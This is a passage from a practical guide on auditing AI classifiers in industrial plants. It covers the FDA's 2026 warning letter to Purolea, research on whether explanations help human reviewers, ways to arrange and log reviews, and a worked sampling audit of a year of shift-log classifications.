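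A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warning letter of 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), describes a case in which no one reviewed the AI's work. Purolea, a Michigan firm, made homeopathic products for conditions such as shingles. During an October 2025 inspection, it told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. The investigators pointed out that Purolea had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, that is, showing that the process reliably produces the intended product. The firm replied that it hadn't known of this legal requirement because the AI agent never mentioned it.

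FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a manufacturer's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. Purolea violated this rule by not checking that its AI-generated documents were accurate and compliant. The firm had already stopped production, but if it resumes and uses AI for manufacturing compliance, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any AI agent's output or recommendations.

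Besides the problem with AI, the investigators found insects in the building and products released without microbiological tests. A lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) thought that the FDA objected to the missing review, not to the use of AI. The lawyer also thought that nobody at the firm knew enough to see that the AI was wrong.

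Purolea's AI wrote documents and did not classify anything, so the letter sets no general rule for classification records. But its demand for review of "any output or recommendations" could easily cover a classifier that grades manufacturing deviations at a medicines plant. Purolea's excuse was that it relied on the AI to flag every requirement. A supervisor who reads only the entries labelled "safety event" relies on the classifier in the same way, and will miss a gas smell filed under another category.

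A quality unit can read a new procedure from beginning to end, but a classifier that labels one photograph a second produces 86,400 labels a day. The letter gives no guidance on how to review labels at that rate or what record a review should leave.

### Whether explanations help reviewers catch mistakes

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest industrial experiment, run at a Siemens factory in Switzerland in 2021. Forty-eight workers each judged 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with a photograph of a defect-free board for reference. Every worker saw an AI quality score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of the suspected defect. The researchers later ran a similar test with 113 radiologists and 50 chest X-rays.

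| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

The heat maps helped the factory workers catch more of the AI's mistakes without slowing them down. Radiologists with heat maps became more accurate because they followed more of the AI's correct outputs. They also overruled fewer of its wrong ones, though that difference could be chance. The AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong on only about five images in each set, so the figures for wrong outputs rest on few cases. The main factory results exclude two workers who approved every board, the kind of reviewer an auditor worries about most, but the improvement held when the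 researchers included them.

A heat map that highlights the wrong place can mislead inspectors. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) simulated inspection in a chocolate factory and tracked people's eye movements. Highlighting the faulty bar helped, but when the highlight marked an intact bar and the fault was elsewhere, people searched the rest of the mould less and looked at the fault less often. A plant should therefore test its heat maps for faithfulness before showing them to inspectors.

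Written explanations have been less helpful. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction and others also saw its explanation. Neutrally worded explanations made people follow the prediction significantly more often, but no style of explanation improved their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

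People can find an AI's advice more persuasive when its parts agree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice. They followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments from the photographs and from the specifications matched, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments matched. A supervisor could similarly trust a classification too much because its label, high score and stated reason fit together.

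Logic questions gave a different result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people answered questions from the US law school admission test. With written explanations, people corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, up from 27.5%, and agreed with 89.2% of its right answers, up from 62.5%. One likely reason is that readers can check each step of the argument against the question. Showing only the evidence also worked well in a fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). When the AI's judgement was right, people who saw its evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the AI was wrong, seeing the evidence made no significant difference.

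Explanations therefore seem most useful when reviewers can check them against something, such as a reference board. Highlighting "seal weeping" in the full entry, next to the manual's rule on gland adjustments, lets the supervisor check the label against the evidence. A rationale such as "A leaking shaft seal indicates wear" doesn't help with that check, because it sounds equally sensible whether the label is right or wrong. If the plant shows the rationale at all, it should do so only after the supervisor has chosen a label.

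Experienced supervisors may be less likely to over-rely on AI than people recruited online. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of over-reliance where experts did tasks from their own jobs. But *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image explanations didn't significantly reduce the loss.

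### Ways to arrange the review

Most reviewers see the AI's label first and then accept or change it. This is quick, but accepting can become a habit, especially if it is easier than correcting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A review screen with one button for "accept" and a compulsory text box for "change" also makes correcting harder than accepting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a reason for agreement as well as for changes. Seeing AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). A supervisor who sees a suggested category for "P-204 noise?" may accept it when they should ask the operator.

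The supervisor can instead choose a label before seeing the AI's. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a version in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person decides if they disagree. They calculated how it would have performed on ten existing datasets, including medical diagnoses and fake videos. It was more accurate on all ten than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, which would be about 7 to 16 entries a day in a log of 33 daily entries.

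The gain came from cases where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, separate judgement did about 12 points worse than advice, because people tended to make the same mistakes as the AI and each other. For P-204, the supervisor and the model might both mistake a leaking seal for degradation, and because they agreed, nobody would open the manual. The arrangement also fails if supervisors enter any label just to reveal the AI's answer. The plant would then see first labels that are often wrong, or nearly all the same, followed by a switch to the AI's label.

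In a blind sample, a reviewer labels randomly chosen entries without seeing the AI's output. This gives the plant an error rate that the AI's suggestions haven't influenced, but it corrects few records. If 10% of a year's 12,000 labels are wrong, a sample of 600 will find about 60 errors and leave about 1,140 uncorrected. The sample also stops being blind if the reviewer can look up the AI's label in the maintenance system, and a sudden rise in agreement between the reviewer and the AI would be a reason to check for that.

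For shift logs, a plant can combine these arrangements. Supervisors judge first on every entry below the review threshold, and a different person labels a blind sample of all entries, including those the software accepted without human review. A fast camera line leaves no time for people to judge first, so the plant relies more on the blind sample there.

### Signs that review has stopped working

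An approval rate means little without the classifier's error rate for comparison. Suppose supervisors review 500 labels, of which 82% are right and about 90 are wrong. If they accept 495, about 85 wrong labels have passed, even if all five changes were correct. The same 99% approval rate would be reasonable for a classifier that is right 99% of the time.

Review times also need careful interpretation. The Siemens workers did well with about five seconds per photograph. That is enough time to read an eight-word entry, but not to phone the pump house or look up a rule. Forty approvals in one minute more strongly suggest that the supervisor clicked without reading, unless they had already worked through a printed list.

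A decline in comments can also be a sign that review is weakening. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that at one company, the share of code changes that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed near 50%. Asking reviewers how sure they are is a poor check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who supervised an AI agent on programming tasks were often highly confident while missing its hidden defects. Frequent corrections don't prove that review is good either, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out, so somebody also has to read individual cases.

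The most direct test is to plant wrong labels and count how many the supervisors catch. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this, with software that blocks the planted errors before they have any effect. The catch rate can be too flattering, because errors that someone invents may be easier to spot than the classifier's own. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for checking this in software security, which also fits classification:

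ratio = share of entries still wrong after review / (classifier's error rate × reviewers' miss rate on planted errors)

Suppose the classifier mislabels 10% of entries and supervisors miss 20% of the errors planted to test them. If they missed the classifier's own errors equally often, 2% of entries would still be wrong after review. If a blind check finds that 6% are wrong, three times that rate, the supervisors are missing 60% of the classifier's errors. Planting mistakes that the classifier has made before would make the test more realistic.

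### What to log about a review

The `review` block in the P-204 record gives the outcome, the reviewer and a time. It doesn't show what the supervisor saw or checked. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* calls this kind of omission the interaction-trace gap. System logs usually hold inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who decides, or from oversight that nobody exercised. The paper proposes six items to record, which could apply to the pump like this:

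| Item | What the plant would record |
|---|---|
| Authority transitions | The software passed the decision to a supervisor because the score was below the threshold |
| Declared and observed role of the system | The procedure describes the classifier as a source of suggestions, but supervisors change only one label in 500 |
| Oversight checkpoints | When the supervisor opened the entry, saw the AI's label and decided |
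| Repair episodes | The supervisor changed the label, and why |
| Grounding signals | The supervisor checked the manual and phoned the pump house |
| Final decision ownership | `supervisor_07` answers for the label |

The paper illustrates its schema with an invented hiring process and a court case about an airline's chatbot, so its value in a plant is untested. It also argues that ordinary system logs are not enough to satisfy Article 12 of the AI Act in high-risk work shared between people and AI. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more cautiously that a bare log may meet part of the recording duty but can still fail to show that effective human oversight was possible, which a separate article covers.

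If the supervisor had judged first and corrected the label, the block might look like this:

```json
"review": {
  "reviewer": "supervisor_07",
  "may_change_label": true,
  "opened": "2026-01-14T07:06:20+01:00",
  "first_label": "routine_work",
  "model_label_shown": "2026-01-14T07:08:45+01:00",
  "shown": ["input_text", "evidence_span", "label", "manual_rule"],
  "final_label": "routine_work",
  "basis": "Phoned pump house, seal dry. Gland adjustment is routine unless leak persists.",
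  "closed": "2026-01-14T07:10:00+01:00"
}
```

The model's own label stays in `model_output`, so an auditor can compare all three labels. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends the same comparison for doctors, including counting the cases where they changed a correct first judgement to a wrong one. The `basis` field is the most useful part because the auditor can ask the pump house about the call. The times are weaker evidence, since an open screen doesn't prove anyone was reading it.

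### The objection that these logs watch workers

A log like this also records how fast each supervisor works and how often each one disagrees with the classifier. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that detailed logs can expose workers to surveillance, and calls for limits on what the logs are used for, who may read them and how long the company keeps them. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose logs identified the organisation using its AI but not the individual reviewer. Recording the reviewer's identity could have conflicted with data privacy.

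Monitoring reviewers can also make their work worse. In the experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), the AI was at least as accurate as every worker. When the workers' reliance on it became visible, they gained less from its advice, and a quarter of those who would otherwise have used its help to outperform it no longer did. Supervisors who know that managers count their overrides might reject good labels to look diligent.

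The plant can monitor reviewers less and still keep most of the evidence. The reviewer's code, the labels and the basis for the decision belong in the record for as long as the plant keeps it. The exact times can go in a separate file that is kept for less time, though for a high-risk system the AI Act's six-month minimum may apply to them. Managers can see the results of planted errors by shift instead of by person, under a written rule against using them for pay or discipline. Shift averages could hide one supervisor who approves everything, so whoever holds the list matching codes to names should still be able to see each person's rates.

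## Auditing a year of classifications: a worked example

An auditor can learn little from review records before knowing whether the log is complete and how often the labels are wrong, so a full audit examines them last. This example follows all the steps in order. The plant, the auditor and every result are invented.

In one year, the plant's classifier produced 12,000 records from shift-log entries. It flagged 600 entries for a supervisor to review, with labels such as "safety event" or "equipment degradation". It labelled the other 11,400 as routine, and nobody reviewed those. The plant's procedure requires a record for every entry and a supervisor's review of every flagged entry within one shift. It also requires that fewer than 1% of the entries labelled routine be missed events.

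### The audit plan

The auditor fixes the plan before opening any records:

| Step | Question | Records examined | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconcile the count | Does every log entry have a record? | All | An entry without a record, or a record without an entry |
| Check numbers and hashes | Did anyone change a record after the plant saved it? | All | A repeated number, or a hash that doesn't match |
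| Replay | Can the recorded model give the recorded label? | 200 at random | A label that never reappears with the original versions |
| Relabel | Are the labels right? | 299 routine and 59 flagged, at random | Any missed event among the 299, or any wrong label among the 59 |
| Test explanations | Did the quoted words produce the label? | 100 entries labelled "equipment degradation", at random | Removing the words changes fewer than 80 labels |
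| Inspect reviews | Did supervisors check the flagged entries? | 59 flagged, at random, and 20 planted errors | A missing or late review, or more than four planted errors missed |

The auditor first checks that the set of records is complete, because a sample from an incomplete set can mislead. ISO's January 2025 draft of ISO 19011 warns that sampling insufficient and inaccurate data gives no useful result.

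### How many records to check

If a share p of the entries is wrong, the chance that n random entries contain no error is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random records contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor chooses n so that this chance is at most 5%. For p = 5%, 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485, so finding no errors in 59 random records supports, at 95% confidence, an error rate below 5%. For p = 1%, 0.99²⁹⁹ is 0.0495, so finding none in 299 records supports a rate below 1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1%, only about one in 20 samples of 299 records would contain no errors.

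| Random entries checked, no error found | Error rate is below | Errors this still allows among 11,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | About 570 |
| 149 | 2% | About 228 |
| 299 | 1% | About 114 |
| 598 | 0.5% | About 57 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | About 11 |

The size of the log hardly affects these sample sizes. For a sample of 299 from 11,400 entries, an exact calculation lowers the 114 only to 112.

A rule that allows no errors will often fail a plant that is well within its limit. If the plant's true rate of missed events were 0.3%, a sample of 299 would contain at least one miss 59% of the time. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, distinguishes the risk of trusting a control too much from the risk of trusting it too little, and treats the second as a matter of efficiency. A larger sample reduces the second risk. With 628 entries and two misses allowed, the auditor has the same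 protection against accepting a plant with a rate of 1%, and a plant with a rate of 0.3% passes about 71% of the time. An earlier wording of the standard therefore has auditors consider the likely rate of errors when they set the sample size, along with the rate they can tolerate and the risk they can accept.

If the first sample fails, the auditor can't draw another and report the better one. With a true rate of 1%, a second attempt raises the chance of getting at least one clean sample from 5% to nearly 10%. ISO 28596 (ISO, 2022) provides two-stage plans for cases where inspection is expensive and a second sample is acceptable. The auditor has to choose such a plan before drawing the first sample.

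This arithmetic assumes a random sample. The plant offers the auditor every entry from January. ACCA's *Audit sampling*, from a professional body for accountants, explains that auditors rarely use such blocks because they support no conclusion beyond the period examined. Entries from January could not show the effect of a software update in June. The auditor draws the random numbers personally, and only after receiving the year's last hash, so that nobody can alter the chosen records beforehand.

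Auditors may also pick records by judgement, such as all the entries about one troublesome compressor. This can be the quickest way to find a fault, but ISO's draft notes that it gives no statistical estimate of uncertainty.

### Reconciling the count and checking the hashes

The auditor reads the entry numbers directly from the shift-log system instead of the classifier team's export. The numbers run to 12,031, but there are only 12,000 classification records. Of the 31 entries without a record, 28 are from one night in August when the classifier was offline. Their text is still in the log, so the auditor has experts read all 28, and they find three events that needed a flag. The remaining three entries have no text because the plant lost part of the log in a server fault, so the auditor cannot determine whether they described such events.

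Operators may not write everything down in the shift log, so the auditor makes a rough check of its completeness by predicting the number of entries. With three shifts a day and about 11 entries per shift, a year should bring about 12,045 entries, close to the 12,031 numbers issued. According to AUASB's summary, the proposed revision of ISA 520, the standard on analytical procedures, would have financial auditors set a threshold for such comparisons and investigate any larger difference. The auditor compares each month's total with its prediction and sets the threshold at 10%. A week without entries would lower a month's total by about 23%, which exceeds the threshold, but this check would miss a single unreported leak.

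No entry number occurs twice, and all 12,000 records match their hashes. The 365 nightly roots match the copies the auditor obtained from the outside timestamping service. According to AUASB, the proposed ISA 500 would not require auditors to consider the authenticity of every record. A hash chain makes it easy to check them all anyway, because software can go through the whole year in seconds.

### Replaying 200 records

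The results match those of the earlier example with 200 stored inputs. Five labels are unstable, and no mismatch remains unexplained once the plant restores the old program for expanding "PRV". This supports a rate of unexplained mismatches below 1.5%, so there could still be up to about 180 among the 12,000 records.

Auditors often test an automated control only a few times because they assume software does the same thing every time. The five unstable labels show that this assumption can fail for a language model. According to the AUASB, the proposed ISA 330, which covers auditors' responses to risk, includes new material on how emerging technologies may affect the consistency of automated controls.

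### Relabelling a sample without the AI's labels

The auditor removes the labels, scores, reasons and supervisors' notes from the 299 routine and 59 flagged entries, then shuffles the entries together. Engineers who received the two groups separately would soon guess what the classifier had decided. Two engineers from outside the shift crews label every entry using the coding manual, and a third settles their disagreements. At two minutes an entry, the first two need about 24 hours between them. Under the plan, a routine entry that is too vague to classify counts as a miss, because the classifier should have returned "undecided".

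The engineers agree with all 59 flagged labels, which supports an error rate below 5% among the 600. Among the 299 routine entries, they find two missed events, both involving pressure relief valves that opened.

With two misses, the upper limit is the rate p at which a sample of 299 would contain two or fewer only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁹⁹ + 299 × p × (1 − p)²⁹⁸ + 44,551 × p² × (1 − p)²⁹⁷ = 0.05

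The three terms are the chances of finding none, one and two, and 44,551 is the number of ways to choose two entries out of 299. The solution is about 2.1%, or about 240 of the 11,400 routine entries. The best single estimate is lower, at 2 / 299, or about 76 entries.

The classifier missed a much larger share of events than the 2.1% rate suggests, because most entries really are routine. If all 600 flagged entries are right and another 240 events went unflagged, it found 600 of 840 events and missed 29%. Even a sample with no errors would have allowed for up to 114 missed events, or 16%.

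The plant had proposed that the engineers check only the 600 flagged entries, since those matter most. That check would reveal nothing about missed events, which are entries that the classifier didn't flag. A plant that missed no events and a plant that missed 400 could hand over the same 600 correct records. Checking all 600 would also take more work than checking the 299 routine entries.

*Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the FRC, describes a similar danger. In its example, an AI tool selects high-risk contracts for financial auditors to test, and the auditors may believe they have no responsibilities for the rest. The FRC's remedy is to train auditors to watch for signs of trouble in the remaining contracts while they test the selected ones. Testing a random sample of the remaining contracts would be a much stronger check.

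Both missed entries contain "PRV" and date from after the abbreviation update. The auditor searches for all such entries and finds 21 missed events, including the two from the sample. The auditor should not set this group aside and use the remaining 297 sampled entries, which have no errors, to bring the limit back to about 1%, because that would mean choosing which group to remove after seeing where the errors were. The plant should correct the program, rerun the affected entries and let the auditor draw a new sample.

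### Testing the explanations

The auditor reruns 100 random entries labelled "equipment degradation" without the words the classifier quoted as evidence. This changes 36 labels, fewer than the required 80. Replacing the equipment tag with that of a machine seldom mentioned in the log changes 58 labels. The labels therefore often depend on which machine the operator was writing about, as with P-204.

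The plant already knew this from its November test, which had failed. The recorded action was to stop presenting the quoted words as causes, but the file the plant prepared for the audit still lists them in a column headed "Reason for label". Checking whether someone carried out a recorded action takes minutes, and here it produces a finding that needs no statistics.

### Inspecting the reviews

All 59 sampled reviews name a supervisor and took place within one shift. Only eight mention anything beyond the entry, such as a phone call or a look at the pump. The auditor checks those eight against the phone log and work orders, and they match.

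Supervisors accepted 594 of the 600 flagged labels. That is not alarming by itself, because the engineers found no wrong labels among the 59 they checked. The planted errors are more informative. Supervisors caught only 13 of the 20, so this step fails. With so few cases, the true catch rate could be between about 41% and 85%, so the auditor should report the count, not a percentage.

### Using AI to search for missed events

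Up to 240 missed events may remain, and reading all 11,400 routine entries twice would take the engineers about 760 hours. The auditor considers having a second language model read them instead.

FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes its guidance on such tools as the first from any audit regulator. The guidance is for firms that audit accounts, but much of it applies to a plant. It says AI can examine a whole population where people would take a sample, though the result for each item may be less conclusive. It also recommends having one model review another's work, because models may differ in their capabilities and biases. FRC considers even a second reading by the same model meaningful if its instructions set different priorities, but gives no measurements to support this. An auditor should be cautious about relying on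 a second reading of this kind, since new instructions don't remove a gap in what the model learned.

Suppose the auditor first tests the second model on 100 invented events, and it catches 80. The auditor then runs it on all the routine entries, and the engineers confirm that eight of the entries it flags are missed events. If the model also caught 80% of the real missed events, there would be 8 / 0.8 = 10 in total. That estimate is too low, because the search for "PRV" had already found 21.

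The second model caught only three of the 21 because the auditor gave it the text after the plant's software had expanded the abbreviations. Both models received "pressure reducing valve lifted, reset" and classified it as harmless. When the auditor repeated the run with the operators' original words, the second model caught 17. FRC calls a related problem amplification risk, in which a small error in one component grows as other components process its output.

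Models can also share errors that are harder to remove, because they may have learned from much of the same text. Two developers' models might both read a local nickname for a gas alarm as a person's name. The auditor can reduce the overlap by choosing a model from another developer, writing new instructions and hiding the first model's label and reason. The auditor still won't know whether the errors are independent, so agreement between the two models is weak evidence that an entry is routine.

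The second model is therefore useful for finding events but not for estimating how many remain. Once the engineers confirm an event, it doesn't matter how the auditor found it. To estimate how many remain, the auditor needs people to label a random sample of the entries that both models called routine. If the second model flagged 150 entries, 11,250 would be left, and even if a random sample of 299 of those contained no events, there could still be about 112 missed events.

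To keep users from misinterpreting a tool's output, FRC suggests including the chain of thought that led to it. The auditor should treat that text as a lead, like any other rationale. The tool also needs its own provenance record so that others can check the audit. FRC advises firms to test a tool for each use, including on unusual cases and known weaknesses, and gives updates that materially alter its performance as a reason to test again. According to IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026), the board is also planning non-binding guidance on AI tools in audits.

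### Weighing mixed results and wording the findings

The audit has produced good and bad results, and the auditor shouldn't average them. Under the proposed ISA 330, as AUASB describes it, auditors must not respond to risk in ways that favour evidence confirming the accounts or exclude evidence contradicting them. IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* presents the proposals as based on principles instead of particular technologies. They therefore set no pass mark for a classifier, so the plant's procedure and the audit plan have to supply one.

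**Intact hashes with poor labels.** The hashes make the bad labels better evidence against the classifier, because the plant can't blame later tampering. The auditor has to word the result precisely. Two misses in 299 is 0.7%, which is below the plant's limit of 1%, so the sample doesn't prove that the plant exceeded the limit. It fails to show that the plant met it. The auditor could write:

> "All 12,000 records match their hashes and the timestamped roots, and we found no sign of later changes. Two of 299 randomly chosen routine entries described events that the classifier should have flagged. At 95% confidence, up to about 2.1% of routine entries, or some 240, may be missed events, so the sample does not show that the rate is below the required 1%."

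The 21 missed relief-valve events belong in a separate finding. They are a definite failure of the software update, whatever the overall rate.

**Good labels with unfaithful reasons.** The flagged labels are good enough for counting last year's degradation reports. They are a poor basis for predicting how the classifier will treat a new pump, because the tag influenced many of them and a new pump has no history. The auditor could write:

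> "Engineers agreed with all 59 flagged labels they checked, which supports an error rate below 5% among the flagged entries. Removing the quoted words changed 36 of 100 'equipment degradation' labels, short of the required 80. The plant should not present these words as the reason for a label."

**Good tests with missing entries.** The random samples came from the 12,000 records, so they support no conclusion about the 31 entries without one. Those entries may well be unusual, since the fault that stops a classifier can also disturb the plant. The auditor can add a worst case. If the 299 routine entries had been clean, the limit would have been 114 missed events, and the three lost entries could raise it only to 117. With 400 lost entries, the worst case would be 514, and the clean sample would hardly matter. The auditor could write:

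> "We replayed 200 random records and found no unexplained mismatch. Of the 12,031 log entries, 31 have no classification record, so our sample results do not cover them. Engineers read 28 of these and found three events. The plant could not supply the text of the remaining three entries, so we cannot determine what they reported."

The maintenance manager objects to one of the two misses in the sample, arguing that the valve opened during a planned test. If the manager is right, the limit falls from about 2.1% to 1.6%, or 180 entries. Under the published edition of ISO 19011, auditors should report significant obstacles and any unresolved disagreements with the audited organisation. The auditor therefore reports both figures and the manager's argument. The lost log text is one of the obstacles to report. Under ISO's draft, the auditor would also warn in the report that the sample may not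 be representative.

The plant would prefer to publish "Independent audit confirms 99.3% accuracy", since 297 of the 299 routine labels were right. The auditor should refuse to sign this because the figure covers only routine entries, and a program that labelled every entry "routine" without reading it could score about as well on them.
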